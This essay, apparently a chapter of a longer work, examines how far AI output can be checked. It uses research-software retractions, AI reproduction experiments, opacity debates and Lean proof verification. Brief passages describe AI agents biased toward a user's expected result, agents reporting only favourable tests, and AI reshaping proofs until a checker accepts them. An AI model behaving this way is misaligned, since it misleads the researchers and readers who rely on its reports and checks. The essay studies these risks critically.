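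A user can still read a formula that an AI system wrote. If it averages rows 30 to 44 instead of 30 to 49, a colleague can find the mistake the way Herndon did. But a person can now produce a large workbook in minutes, while inspecting it takes as long as before. For the reasons given in the previous section, the inspector also can't rely on the AI system's explanation of what a formula was for. In the two-country example, someone who asked for average growth in high-debt countries without mentioning weights might receive either -2.6% or 1.9% and never learn that there had been a choice of weights.

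In August 2025 Microsoft began testing COPILOT, an Excel function that uses a language model to fill cells according to a typed instruction, such as a request to sort customer comments into complaints and praise. Microsoft warned that the same instruction might produce different answers later. It advised users not to rely on the function for numerical calculations or for work with legal or regulatory consequences, and to use Excel's ordinary formulas whenever they needed accuracy or reproducible results.

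A colleague who clicks on such a cell will find the instruction but no rule that explains why one comment counted as a complaint and another didn't. Herndon needed only the file, but this colleague would also have to classify a sample of the comments by hand and compare the results. Even if the function were right 99% of the time and its errors were independent, a column of 100 answers would have a 63% chance of containing at least one mistake. That may not matter to a manager who wants a rough idea of what customers think, but it would matter if a later formula used each answer to decide who received a refund.

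Microsoft's warning is clear, so an accountant who used the function to calculate a tax bill would deserve most of the blame for such a mistake. But Microsoft put the function in a program that people expect to do exact, repeatable arithmetic, and someone who receives the finished workbook may see only a column of values, with no sign that a language model produced them.

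## Retractions caused by bugs in research software

Scientists do much of their analysis with programs they write themselves, and often only the author reads the code. A coding error makes a program compute something other than what its author intended. If an error undermines a published paper, the journal may issue a *retraction*, a formal notice that readers can no longer rely on the paper. Most notices are about a paragraph long, but some explain what went wrong and why the authors' checks missed it.

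### A protein in mirror image

In December 2006 Geoffrey Chang, a structural biologist at the Scripps Research Institute in California, and his colleagues retracted three papers from *Science*. Two more retractions followed in other journals. The papers described the shapes of MsbA and EmrE, two bacterial proteins that carry substances across cell membranes. According to the retraction notice, the cause was a data-conversion program that was not part of any standard package. *A Sign, a Flipped Structure, and a Scientific Flameout of Epic Proportions*, a 2007 blog post, adds that the laboratory had inherited the program from a neighbouring one.

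To find a protein's shape, crystallographers fire X-rays at a protein crystal and measure how strongly it scatters them in many directions. Adding heavy atoms, such as mercury, creates small differences between pairs of measurements that would otherwise match. The sign of these differences distinguishes the protein from its mirror image. Chang's program swapped the two measurements in each pair, which reversed every sign, so the group got a mirror-image map and tried to fit a normal protein into it.

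The crystallographer Brian Matthews doubted that the program could explain so much. Proteopedia's *Retractions and Fraud* quotes him as writing in 2007 that a mirror-image map "should immediately signal that an error had occurred". He also pointed out that the group had discounted very poor agreement between its first model and the data.

Jeffrey (2009), in *Analysis of errors in the structure determination of MsbA*, tested part of this by taking measurements from two other proteins, one set sharp and one blurred, reversing the signs and running the usual software. The usual measures of quality were almost the same as for the correct data. Crystallographers look for the heavy atoms first, and this search always has two mirror-image solutions. Normally only the correct one gives a readable map, but with the signs reversed, only the wrong one does. In a sharp map the mistake would have been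 easy to notice, because the protein's spirals would have turned the wrong way. Chang's first map of MsbA was too blurred to show this clearly.

A sign error could therefore have produced the map, but Jeffrey's analysis supports Matthews about what happened next. Crystallographers keep some measurements out of the fitting and calculate how badly the finished model predicts them, much as engineers test a network on photographs held back from training. Chang's model did badly on this test. The group attributed this to disorder in the crystal and fitted 16 overlapping copies of the protein instead of one, which improved the score by 7 percentage points. Because the crystal contained repeated copies of the protein and the group had chosen the held-back measurements at random, some of them resembled measurements used in the fitting. Jeffrey concludes that getting the score into a publishable range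 seems to have mattered more than checking how well the model fitted the map.

Chang told Jeffrey that the program's source code was unavailable, so nobody outside the laboratory could check the explanation directly. In an interview for Gawrylewski's *Retractions unsettle structural bio*, Chang said the fault was in about ten lines of code and admitted, "I didn't question it then".

The error was exposed in September 2006, when Roger Dawson and Kaspar Locher published the structure of a related protein that looked quite different from Chang's. Other scientists had suspected a mistake for years because Chang's structures conflicted with biochemical experiments. Petsko (2007), in *And the second shall be first*, reports that some of them could not publish results that contradicted Chang's, and that at least one had a grant application rejected for the same reason. Chang later explained the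 error and apologised. Petsko argues that the only reliable test of a structure is whether it makes sense given what scientists already know about the protein.

### Two swapped groups

Petsko's test would have been less helpful for a hospital trial that the medical journal *JAMA* published in 2018. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University had randomly assigned 240 patients with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lung condition, to either usual care or a three-month programme in which specially trained nurses helped patients manage the disease. The researchers reported that the programme reduced hospital admissions and emergency visits, as one would hope.

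In October 2019 the researchers retracted their paper on a COPD programme and published a corrected version with the opposite result. According to AJMC's *Journal Retracts, Republishes COPD Study After Authors Find Intervention Created Harm* (2019), patients in the programme had an average of 1.40 COPD-related admissions and emergency visits over six months, compared with 0.72 for patients outside it.

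The original data labelled the groups 1 and 2. Someone had converted these labels to 0 and 1, a common format for statistical software, but assigned them the wrong way round. According to the retraction notice, quoted in part in FlowingData's *Study retracted after finding a mistaken recoding of the data*, the analyst had run test programs. Their output showed a variable called "arm" but not which group each number stood for.

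Statistical tests of that kind cannot detect a swap. Suppose *x* is 1 for patients in the programme and 0 for the others, and the software fits the equation

visits = *a* + *bx*,

where *b* is the effect of the programme. If someone swaps the labels, the software receives *x*′ = 1 − *x* instead, and the same data give

visits = (*a* + *b*) − *bx*′.

With the corrected averages, *a* is 0.72 and *b* is 0.68. After the swap, the software would report 1.40 and −0.68. The margin of error, the p-value and the quality of the fit would all be the same, and including more patients would only have made the wrong answer look more certain.

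The swap affected every patient, so comparing one patient's original assignment with the label in the analysed file would have revealed it. That check would have been more useful than further statistical tests. The university's biostatistics centre now requires verification at the beginning and end of every trial analysis.

Swaps like this are not rare. Other retraction notices describe reversed control groups and reversed answers to survey questions. In March 2024, a *JAMA* journal retracted a trial that had found vaping better than nicotine gum for quitting smoking. According to Retraction Watch's *Paper claiming vaping tops nicotine gum for smoking cessation retracted* (2024), the researchers themselves had told the editors about "significant coding errors" and other problems two months after publication.

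### Software that passed its check

Anyone who relies on a test assumes that the system stays the same afterwards and doesn't behave differently because someone is testing it. Both assumptions can fail even for ordinary research code.

In 2013 researchers retracted two papers about blood tests in patients taking statins. They had written a program to replace the patients' identifiers with anonymous ones in both the blood samples and the clinical records. The result passed quality control, but somebody accidentally ran the program again. This replaced the correct identifiers with random ones, so blood results no longer matched the right patients. The researchers wrote that they did not understand how or why this had happened.

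A retracted study of autism and brain structure in *JAMA Psychiatry* relied on a function that estimated whether a brain scan came from a man or a woman. If the researchers supplied the correct answers, as they would in a test, the function returned the probability of the correct answer. Otherwise, it returned the probability of a default answer, such as "male", so the same number meant different things in testing and in use.

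Neither program had a goal or had learned anything after its makers tested it. These cases support the tool view to some extent, because the remedies are ordinary: repeating the check after the last change and running it under the conditions of real use. Someone reading the code could also have found both modes of the autism study's function, but nobody can search an AI model's weights for a separate test mode this way.

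### One program in many laboratories

Jeffrey advises crystallographers to use widely tested programs instead of home-made ones. When many laboratories run the same program, more people can notice a fault, but a fault they miss can affect every laboratory at once.

Chemists identify new compounds partly by comparing a measured spectrum with the spectra they calculate for possible structures. Many used a set of Python scripts, known as the Willoughby–Hoye scripts, for part of the calculation. In 2019 Jayanti Bhandari Neupane, Philip Williams and colleagues found that the scripts could give different answers on different computers. The scripts read a folder of files and relied on the operating system to list them in order. Windows did so, but Linux and macOS did not always, and the scripts could then combine mismatched numbers. A chemist who repeated the calculation on the same computer could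 get the same wrong answer every time.

Another shared bug went unnoticed for 15 years. Researchers who scan brains look for clusters of activity too large to be due to chance. In 2016 Anders Eklund, Thomas Nichols and Hans Knutsson reported that one popular program searched a smaller image than it should have, so it allowed for too few chance clusters and made results look more significant than they were. The program's developers had fixed the bug in 2015, but the fix did not correct papers already published. The bug was only part of the problem, because all three software packages in the study relied on assumptions about brain signals that turned out to be wrong.

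Software developers should answer for a bug that no single user could have been expected to find. But the users signed the papers, and only they can tell which results depended on the faulty version. Even they may be unable to tell if they didn't record which version they used. Laboratories that share an AI model are in a similar position, and agreement between two of them is weak evidence if both relied on that model for the result.

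### How often bugs lead to retractions

Single cases don't show how common such errors are. Baldridge, Bellinger and colleagues (2024), in *The Epidemiology of Errors in Data Capture, Management, and Analysis*, read 884 retraction notices for clinical and related papers published from January 2011 to January 2020. They excluded gross misconduct, such as invented data. Problems with preparing or analysing data appeared in 28% of the notices, and problems with generating or acquiring data in 42%.

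The 28% includes unsuitable statistical methods as well as coding errors, so the share due to bugs is lower. The categories were also hard to apply. Half of the notices had 109 words or fewer, and the two people who read each notice initially disagreed about the reason for retraction in nearly a third of cases. Of the 786 papers the group could read in full, 38% did not name the statistical software used, and only 11% stated whether the data were available.

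The median time from publication to retraction was 1.0 year, and a quarter of retractions took longer than 2.4 years. These figures probably understate how long errors last. The group used a database's records as of March 2020, so a paper published in 2019 could appear only if it was retracted quickly.

Authors were among those retracting the paper in 58% of cases. The study's abstract gives 58% as the share of retractions that authors initiated, but its results put that share at 40%. Nearly a third of notices didn't identify who initiated the retraction. Among those that did, the authors' share was 59%, so scientists often report their own mistakes.

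Retraction Watch has described many such cases. One psychologist found a coding error while preparing a follow-up study, and another group retracted its paper three days after learning of a mistake. A doctoral student in the Netherlands found an error that had reversed the result of a paper on attention. People found some of these errors when they returned to old code or data for another reason, which suggests that bugs are most likely to survive in programs nobody opens again.

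Retractions can't show how many papers contain bugs, because a bug that nobody notices doesn't lead to a retraction. They also omit errors that journals handled with a correction, as happened with Reinhart and Rogoff. Baldridge and colleagues cite an estimate that journals retracted about 0.02% of the articles in MEDLINE, a medical database, in 2005–2009.

### Reproducing papers in bulk

A better way to find bugs is to check the code of papers chosen without knowing whether anything is wrong with them. *PaperRepro* (2026) mentions a project in which 347 researchers reproduced 110 social science papers. Abel Brodeur, the economist who led the project, and his colleagues reported in 2024 that more than 85% of the papers' results could be reproduced computationally. They also found coding errors in about a quarter of the papers, not counting minor problems such as missing software packages.

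That is more than a thousand times the retraction rate for medical articles. The fields differ, and many of the errors probably had little effect on the conclusions, but the gap is so large that retractions must reveal only a small fraction of bugs. The papers came from journals that require authors to share their data and code, so the error rate elsewhere could be higher.

The two results also show that a paper can be successfully reproduced and still contain errors. In these projects, *computational reproduction* means running the authors' code on their data and getting the published numbers. Anyone who did this with the COPD trial would have reproduced the false result exactly.

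Writing the analysis again from the paper's description is a stricter test, but it can miss errors already in the data. A second analyst who started from the hospital's original list of assignments would get a result with the opposite sign, and somebody would investigate. But if the labels were already swapped in the file the analyst received, the new analysis would reproduce the error.

### AI systems as error-finders

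Checking a paper by hand costs several hundred dollars, so researchers have tried using AI. In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams at seven events in 2024. Each team had seven hours to reproduce selected results from a published social science paper, look for coding errors and suggest two robustness checks, which are extra calculations to test whether a result holds after a reasonable change of method. At each event, the organisers used two papers with errors they had already found but not made public.

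Some teams worked without AI, and others could use ChatGPT as they liked. Researchers in the AI-led teams had to give the paper and files to ChatGPT and follow its guidance, without looking at the paper, code or data themselves.

| Outcome | Human-only (33 teams) | AI-assisted (35 teams) | AI-led (35 teams) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Average time to reproduce them | 82 minutes | 93 minutes | 180 minutes |
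| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Ran two good robustness checks | 79% | 80% | 46% |

Human-only teams found more than twice as many major errors as AI-assisted teams. An error counted as major if it could in principle affect the paper's claims. The researchers suggest that people with an AI assistant may have shifted some of the responsibility to it.

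That finding is weaker than it looks. The number of major errors found varied widely between teams, and human-only teams that used Stata, a statistics program, found far more than anyone else. When Brodeur and colleagues measured the share of known errors that each team missed, the difference between human-only and AI-assisted teams was about 4 percentage points, too small to distinguish from chance. The AI-led teams did clearly worse on both measures.

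All three groups missed most of the known errors. Teams missed 85% on average, and the adjusted differences between the groups imply miss rates of about 78% for human-only teams, 82% for AI-assisted teams and 93% for AI-led teams. If human-only teams missed errors independently, ten of them working on the same paper would still miss about 8% between them (0.78^10). In practice they would miss more, because some errors are hard for everybody to find, as Panko's spreadsheet experiments showed. The low detection rate also suggests that the earlier project's figure of a quarter is too low, although its reproducers had more time.

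The participants had only one day, and they became co-authors of the study regardless of how well they did, so they may not have tried as hard as a journal's paid checkers would. The experiment also used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which were long out of date when the results appeared in June 2026.

Newer systems are much better at reproducing results. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* describes a standard test of computational reproduction as solved. The score rose sharply when the testers used different software to run the model, and rose further when they fixed some errors in their grading. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh and colleagues (2026) gave 221 tasks to two AI coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, and found that both could reproduce a large share of the results.

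Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) gave agents the harder task of reproducing the analyses in 48 papers from the data and a description of the methods, without the original code. The agents were fairly successful. Some failures were the agents' own mistakes, and others happened because the paper didn't fully describe its methods. Failures of the second kind are useful to readers even though nobody has found a bug.

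In all three tests, however, an agent succeeds by matching a published number. An agent that reproduced the COPD trial's original result would have passed, while one that started from the hospital's records and noticed the swap might have failed. High scores show that AI can take over much of the routine work of running and rewriting code, but they are only indirect evidence that it can find errors. The 2024 experiment measured error-finding directly, though its results may not apply to newer models. Even the AI-led teams' 37% success rate could have been useful for screening papers that nobody would otherwise check.

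### When AI writes the analysis and the report

AI systems also increasingly do the research that others must check. An AI agent can clean the data, choose a statistical method, write and run the code, test it and describe the results. A person can still read the code, as with the AI-written spreadsheet formulas in the previous section. But the agent also decides how to analyze the data and writes the account that a busy reader will rely on.

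Those choices can vary even when the code has no bugs. In one study, 73 teams of human researchers analysed the same data and reached estimates ranging from strongly negative to strongly positive. When researchers gave the same problem to AI agents, Codex varied its methods about as much as the human teams, and Claude Code varied them considerably more. The researchers also tried prompts suggesting which result the user expected. These prompts mainly affected how Claude Code interpreted the results, so someone who checked only the calculation could miss the bias.

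A report can also mislead by leaving out results. Suppose an agent runs 20 independent tests of a useless treatment, each with a 5% chance of wrongly showing a benefit. The chance that at least one test shows a benefit is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. If the agent reports only that test, its conclusion can be false even if all of its code is correct.

People also report their results selectively, often without meaning to deceive, but an instrument does not write the report on its own readings. Chang's program reversed the signs, and Chang's group attributed a poor fit to disorder in the crystal. A reader could separate the measurement from the interpretation and ask different people about each. When one AI agent does both, the same mistaken assumption may affect the code, the tests and the explanation. If an agent wrongly took "1" to mean the control group, it could write code and a test based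 on that assumption, see the code pass, and describe the treatment as a success. In Jeffrey's experiment, the reversed data and the mirror-image solution agreed for a similar reason.

A second AI agent could check the first and would cost much less than a second team of researchers. It would help most if it started from the original records and had no access to the first agent's report. Another copy of the same model might still make the same assumption, so a different model or a person would be better for the most important steps.

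The amount of material to check is also growing. *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (Farach et al., 2026) describes a pilot in which teams used several AI systems to produce research papers. The systems generated work faster than the teams could evaluate it together, and because people worked with the AI in private sessions, their colleagues found it harder to follow what they had done. A pilot is weak evidence about research in general, but The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* reports a similar shift in eight projects, mostly in biology, in which agents repaired or rewrote research programs. Much of the researchers' effort moved from writing code to verifying the results. Some of these programs are essential to whole fields, so an error introduced during rewriting could spread as widely as the old brain-scanning bug.

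Authors are still responsible for a paper when an AI system has done the analysis, and journals can require them to correct or retract it. But the Johns Hopkins researchers could explain their error because they could trace it to a particular step in a file and knew what the labels were supposed to mean. An author who has read only an agent's summary may be unable to do this. Keeping the original data, the code and a record of the agent's steps would make errors easier to trace and explain, and authors who kept none of these would deserve more of the blame for an error they could not trace.

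## Opacity and whether anyone can check the working

A complete record of an AI agent's data, code and commands shows what the agent did, but not why the model behind it produced those steps. A defender of the tool view can answer that ordinary software is opaque too, since almost nobody who reads a weather forecast could follow the program that produced it. Whether AI is opaque in a different way from ordinary software depends on what prevents people from checking each of them.

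### Three sorts of opacity

Some tools are opaque because their owners withhold the working. Readers could not check Reinhart and Rogoff's spreadsheet until Reinhart sent Herndon the file, and they could not check Chang's conversion program because he never published the code. Disclosure solves this problem, and a journal, a court or a large customer can insist on it.

Sometimes the working is available but too long to follow, as in a climate simulation. In 2004 Humphreys imagined slowing such a computation down until someone could examine every step. It would then be transparent in principle, so he concluded that the need for speed causes the opacity. Since nobody can wait that long, scientists check the work indirectly, by checking the equations, running the program on problems with known answers, or writing a second program and comparing the results. Occasionally a mathematician removes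 the opacity by finding a formula that gives the answer directly.

A trained network has no known rule to read, so slowing the mole detector down would not reveal what makes a mole suspicious. A review of Humphreys's 2004 book *Extending Ourselves* already distinguishes processes too fast to follow from those with no explicit algorithm linking inputs to outputs. The direct solution is to find the rule. Failing that, people can test the system or check its answers one at a time.

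A commercial chatbot is usually hard to check because its maker keeps the weights secret, it performs too many calculations to follow, and it has no readable rule. Publishing the weights would solve only the first problem. Ordinary software is often secret and performs too many calculations to follow, but it seldom lacks a readable rule, so if AI's opacity differs in kind, the missing rule is the reason.

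### The dispute over computer simulation

In 2009, philosophers debated in the journal *Synthese* whether even simulations require a new theory of knowledge. In *The Philosophy of Simulation*, Frigg and Reiss argued that simulations "raise few if any new philosophical problems". Other philosophers had said that a simulation creates a kind of parallel world. Frigg and Reiss agreed that scientists who run simulations study a stand-in for what interests them, but so does an engineer who puts a model wing in a wind tunnel, or a doctor who draws conclusions about all patients from the few in a trial. Simulations also mix theory with approximations and improvised adjustments, but physicists did the same with pencil and paper. They thought the remaining problems were mostly mathematical and psychological.

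They also compared an ordinary pendulum with a double one. Solving the double pendulum's equations requires a computer, but their terms mean what they always meant, so the relation between the equations and the world hasn't changed.

Humphreys replied that scientists also have to get from the equations to a prediction, and that in a simulation they do so through a computation no person can inspect. Before the 1940s, theorists could not automate that step. People now face what he called the *anthropocentric predicament*, the problem of how to evaluate methods that exceed their own abilities. He accepted that large human collaborations also produce work that no single member understands, but he thought the opacity in those cases had a very different source.

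The wind-tunnel comparison also applies to AI. Using a mole detector's results on test photographs to predict how well it will work on next year's patients is an old problem, and statisticians know a good deal about it. The pendulum comparison does not carry over, because the detector's weights have no agreed meaning in dermatology. Someone could therefore agree with Frigg and Reiss about simulations and still think trained networks raise a new problem. Schmidt and Blatt observe that people who must decide whether to rely on an opaque system face a practical difficulty, regardless of whether philosophers consider it new.

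### Computational reliabilism

Juan Durán and Nico Formanek proposed computational reliabilism in 2018 as a way to justify relying on opaque programs. It adapts an older view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. For example, people with good eyesight are justified in believing what they see in daylight, even if they know nothing about the retina.

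Durán and Formanek also ask for reasons to think the process is reliable. Schmidt and Blatt list the four sources they suggest, which one can apply to the mole detector:

1. *Verification and validation.* Engineers verify that the software does what its specification requires, and validate it by comparing its answers with biopsy results.
2. *Robustness analysis.* They change the lighting or the camera and see whether the answers hold.
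3. *A history of successful and unsuccessful use.* They find out how similar systems did in other hospitals.
4. *Expert knowledge.* Dermatologists and programmers judge whether the design and the data are sound.

Duede's objection to relying on a track record therefore does not by itself defeat the theory, because the record is only one of its four supports. The other three, though, are weaker for a network than for a simulation. Engineers can verify that the detector's code multiplies correctly, but they have no specification of a suspicious mole to compare the learned rule with, so they have to rely mostly on validation.

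Schmidt and Blatt accept the general approach but object that it doesn't specify how reliable a process must be. Producing more true beliefs than false ones meets only a minimum standard. They argue that the threshold should rise with the moral stakes, so an error rate that is acceptable in a program that sorts holiday photographs could be unacceptable in one that guides a robot around a bomb. They also doubt that evidence of reliability can replace an explanation in every sensitive use.

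### Rare but serious errors

Humphreys made a more direct objection in a 2020 lecture, arguing that a program could be right almost every time and still make an error so bad that people should no longer consider it reliable. Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, takes this as a serious challenge and illustrates it with the Ariane 5 rocket. The rocket broke up about 37 seconds after launch in 1996 because its guidance software tried to store a value for horizontal velocity in a 16-bit format, which cannot hold anything above 32,767. Engineers had reused the software from Ariane 4, where it had worked, without properly checking it against the new rocket's flight path.

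The frequency of errors is a poor guide here because it leaves out how much each error costs. Suppose one program errs in 1 of every 100 cases, at a cost of £10 each time, and another errs in 1 of every 100,000 cases, at a cost of £10 million each time. The first loses an average of 10 pence per case and the second loses £100. By the rule of three, it would also take about 300,000 trials without a failure to support the claim that the second program's error rate is that low.

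Durán replies by distinguishing random errors from systematic ones. If a serious error comes from a temporary fault, such as a corrupted number in memory, users can keep their opinion of the program. To find out which kind of error it is, they should run the program again under similar conditions. If the error recurs, it is almost certainly systematic.

This test suits conventional software better than chatbots, whose answers usually vary from run to run by design. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to a medical question once in 50 runs. A second run would probably give a safe answer, and the user would dismiss the first answer as bad luck. But if 100,000 people asked the question, about 2,000 would get the dangerous answer.

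For systematic errors, Durán's advice depends on what was wrong with the original evidence of reliability:

- The evidence may hold only in some conditions. A face-recognition program tested on uncovered faces may fail when people wear masks, so its users should suspend their trust until the masks come off or engineers adapt the program.
- The evidence may have been the wrong kind from the start. Researchers in 2016 reported a network that identified criminals from photographs with about 95% accuracy, but no theory of crime supported it. Better evidence should displace that figure.
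- Nobody may have looked for the relevant evidence. NarxCare, a program that scores patients' risk of misusing opioids, wrongly flagged a woman as a drug user because her pets' prescriptions were in her name. Durán relies here on doctors and researchers to question such results, and suggests cross-checking the ones with serious consequences.

Durán is right that a single grave error shouldn't automatically disqualify a program, since no doctor would meet that standard. He also admits that his conditions probably don't cover every case. More seriously, most of them deal with how people should revise their opinion after somebody has noticed an error. A doctor looking at a NarxCare score can't tell that a patient is an exception unless she checks the prescriptions herself.

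### What researchers can read in a network

A doctor could do better if researchers found the network's rule. *Interpretability* researchers try to find such rules by working out what a network's internal activity represents and how it leads to an output. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported tracing how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller language models, added 36 and 59. They trained a more readable stand-in for parts of the network. Its elements tend to respond to recognisable things, such as numbers ending in 9. One route through the stand-in estimated the total, while another computed the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they produced 95. When someone asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the school method of carrying the one.

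Researchers can test an account like this by suppressing some of its elements and seeing whether the answer changes as predicted. That makes it better evidence than the model's own explanation, which in this case was wrong. But the group said its method gave a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts it tried. Even a prompt of a few dozen words took people hours to analyze, and the stand-in for the original network left out much of what that network did. An account of how a model adds 36 and 59 also doesn't show whether it uses the same routes for nine-digit numbers.

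Partial accounts of how a network works are still useful for finding bad rules. In an older example that Durán cites, researchers discovered that a program for telling huskies from wolves relied on snow in the background. One such discovery is enough to reject a program. Approving a program from a partial account is much harder, because the unexplained part of the network may contain another bad rule.

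### When the answer can be checked

Opacity doesn't matter much when people can check the answer without knowing where it came from. If a program factors 8,633 into 89 and 97, anyone can multiply the two numbers. Mathematical proofs allow the same kind of check on a far larger scale.

Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians can write definitions, statements and proofs. Its *kernel*, a comparatively small program, accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. It applies the same rules whether the proof was written by a professor, a student or a language model, and a persuasive style doesn't affect the result.

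Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes the largest use of this method so far. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of finite symmetry, such as the 24 ways to rotate a cube so that it looks the same. About 100 mathematicians proved that the list of these building blocks is complete, in more than 500 articles totaling roughly 15,000 pages. In October 2026 the company released a version of the proof that Lean had checked in full. Its staff had directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days, which produced about 43.1 million lines of code.

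Someone who read one line of that code every second for eight hours a day would need about four years to finish. The proof is too long for a person to follow, and the agents that wrote it run on networks with no readable rule. Yet it has been checked more thoroughly than the human original. Formalizing the proof exposed 34 noteworthy problems in the published record, along with many misprints and other small errors. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, an important step in the classification. Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem is true but its published proof was wrong. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues proved it a different way in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

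OpenAI's work on matrix multiplication is a more recent example. A matrix is a square table of numbers, and the schoolbook way to multiply two *n*-by-*n* matrices takes about *n*³ operations. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes about *n*^2.81, and by 2024 others had lowered the exponent to about 2.371. Many researchers expected the lowest possible exponent to be 2. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) explains an OpenAI model's proof, which Lean has accepted, that it is exactly 9/4. For *n* = 10,000, that exponent gives about a billion operations, compared with a trillion for the schoolbook method, ignoring constant factors, which can be large enough to make the method impractical.

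The two halves of the result gained support in different ways. In October OpenAI released a proof that 9/4 is achievable over the complex numbers. Several mathematicians then proved it again with their own arguments, and *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) explains the proof for other specialists. The proof that no method can do better followed on 24 November, in a 111-page paper with a Lean version. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports that by 5 December outsiders had rebuilt the Lean proof and run it through two separate checkers.

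OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced hundreds of results from an unreleased model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, found that only ten came with the prompts used and a summary of the model's attempts. Withholding this working for the rest makes the model harder to study, but it gives no reason to doubt a proof that Lean has accepted. The papers without Lean proofs lack that check, and OpenAI withdrew three of them after someone found a sign error.

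A checked proof can still be poorly understood. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) reports that two outside mathematicians noticed a second important result in the matrix paper, about the size of circuits needed to tell whether all the items in a list are different. Nobody at OpenAI had spotted it. The kernel checks whether a proof is valid, but people still have to read it to find out why it works or what else follows from it.

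### Who checks the checker?

A proof checker is a program, so it can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about whole numbers, and the proof checker Lean accepted it. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, de Moura (2026) explains that the proof exploited a missing check in Lean's kernel. The proof also passed a week-old copy of nanoda, a separately written checker, because of an unrelated bug there. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after receiving a report of the kernel bug.

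de Moura concludes that a second checker still helps, since the false proof needed two different bugs and nanoda's developers had already repaired theirs. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, is less impressed, and knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that had got past the kernel of a proof assistant. The two views are compatible if such errors are rare, but Paulson's point is a warning against counting a second checker as a guarantee.

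Lean's developers have since added a checker called con-leche, which comes with a proof that it never accepts a contradiction. Claude wrote both the checker and the proof under close human supervision. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) notes that people still have to trust the official kernel that checked the proof, the consistency of set theory, and the software that turns con-leche into a running program. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recounts how people used con-leche to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis that appeared in November 2026. Breitner had not seen an AI agent exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to.

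Trust in an enormous, unreadable proof depends on much smaller checking programs whose rules people can read and repair. These checkers are instruments in the classical sense, which is why people can use them to verify the output of a system that may not be an instrument.

### Does the statement say what was meant?

The kernel can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but someone has to confirm that the statement means what people think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, gives a short example. Fermat's Last Theorem concerns the equation

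*a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n*,

and says that it has no solutions in positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. A careless author might write "natural numbers" instead. In Lean these include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the formal statement is false. Lean would accept it as a well-formed statement anyway.

No correct checker would accept a proof of that version, so the mistake would be found. A statement that is accidentally too weak is more dangerous, because it may have a valid proof. In about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not said that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed so.

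The matrix result has a smaller mismatch. The paper's main theorem allows methods that use division, while the Lean statement covers only addition, subtraction and multiplication. Maier considers the difference minor, because Strassen showed in 1973 that over infinite fields, such as the real numbers, division doesn't change the exponent. But someone who knew the subject still had to notice the mismatch and judge its importance.

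Checking the statement is much less work than checking the proof, though it is not always easy. In Axiom's case, Xena counts about 5,600 lines of essential definitions and reports meeting nobody who claimed to have checked all the definitions for the 26 exceptional groups. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof succeeded. This is fairly good evidence that no definition leaves a group out, since an incomplete list would make the theorem false, but weaker evidence that none lets too much in.

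An AI system translating a written proof into Lean can also change the argument until the checker accepts it, as Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) point out in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*. They show that the Lean version of OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, doesn't match the written one. If the formal statement is faithful, an accepted proof still settles the theorem, but it doesn't show that the argument in the paper is correct.

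This resembles the dispute over Reinhart and Rogoff's weights, where a correct calculation could still answer the wrong question. It also helps assign responsibility, because the people who publish a theorem can reasonably answer for its formal statement, which they can read, even if they could never read the proof.

### Forecasts and diagnoses

No program can confirm a diagnosis of "benign" by fixed rules, as the kernel checks a proof, because whether the diagnosis is correct depends on the patient's skin. A biopsy can settle the question, but one reason to use the detector is to avoid unnecessary biopsies.

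Suppose a clinic photographs 10,000 moles, of which 100 are cancerous, and the detector correctly classifies 95% of the cancers and 95% of the harmless moles. It flags 95 cancers and 495 harmless moles. Doctors will biopsy those 590 and discover the false alarms. To find the five cancers the detector missed, they would have to biopsy the other 9,410 moles. In practice they won't, so false alarms will be much easier to find in the clinic's records than missed cancers.

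People can eventually check a forecast against what happened, but too late to help whoever had to act on it. Someone who cancels a trip because of a storm warning can see the next day whether the storm came, and many such checks build up the kind of record that computational reliabilism uses. Acting on a forecast can also remove the evidence needed to check it. If a hospital program predicts sepsis and doctors give antibiotics at once, a patient who stays well may have been saved by the treatment or may never have been in danger.

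In some uses, people can partly check an AI's answer against other evidence. Durán notes that forensic experts who use face recognition can often fall back on DNA, and that the risk grows when there is no DNA and the program's answer decides the case. Similarly, an airline can rely less on an AI refund agent by requiring it to supply a booking number and the clause that justifies each payment, and having ordinary software confirm both. This would catch an invented booking, but not a misjudgment about whether a passenger's illness was serious enough to qualify.

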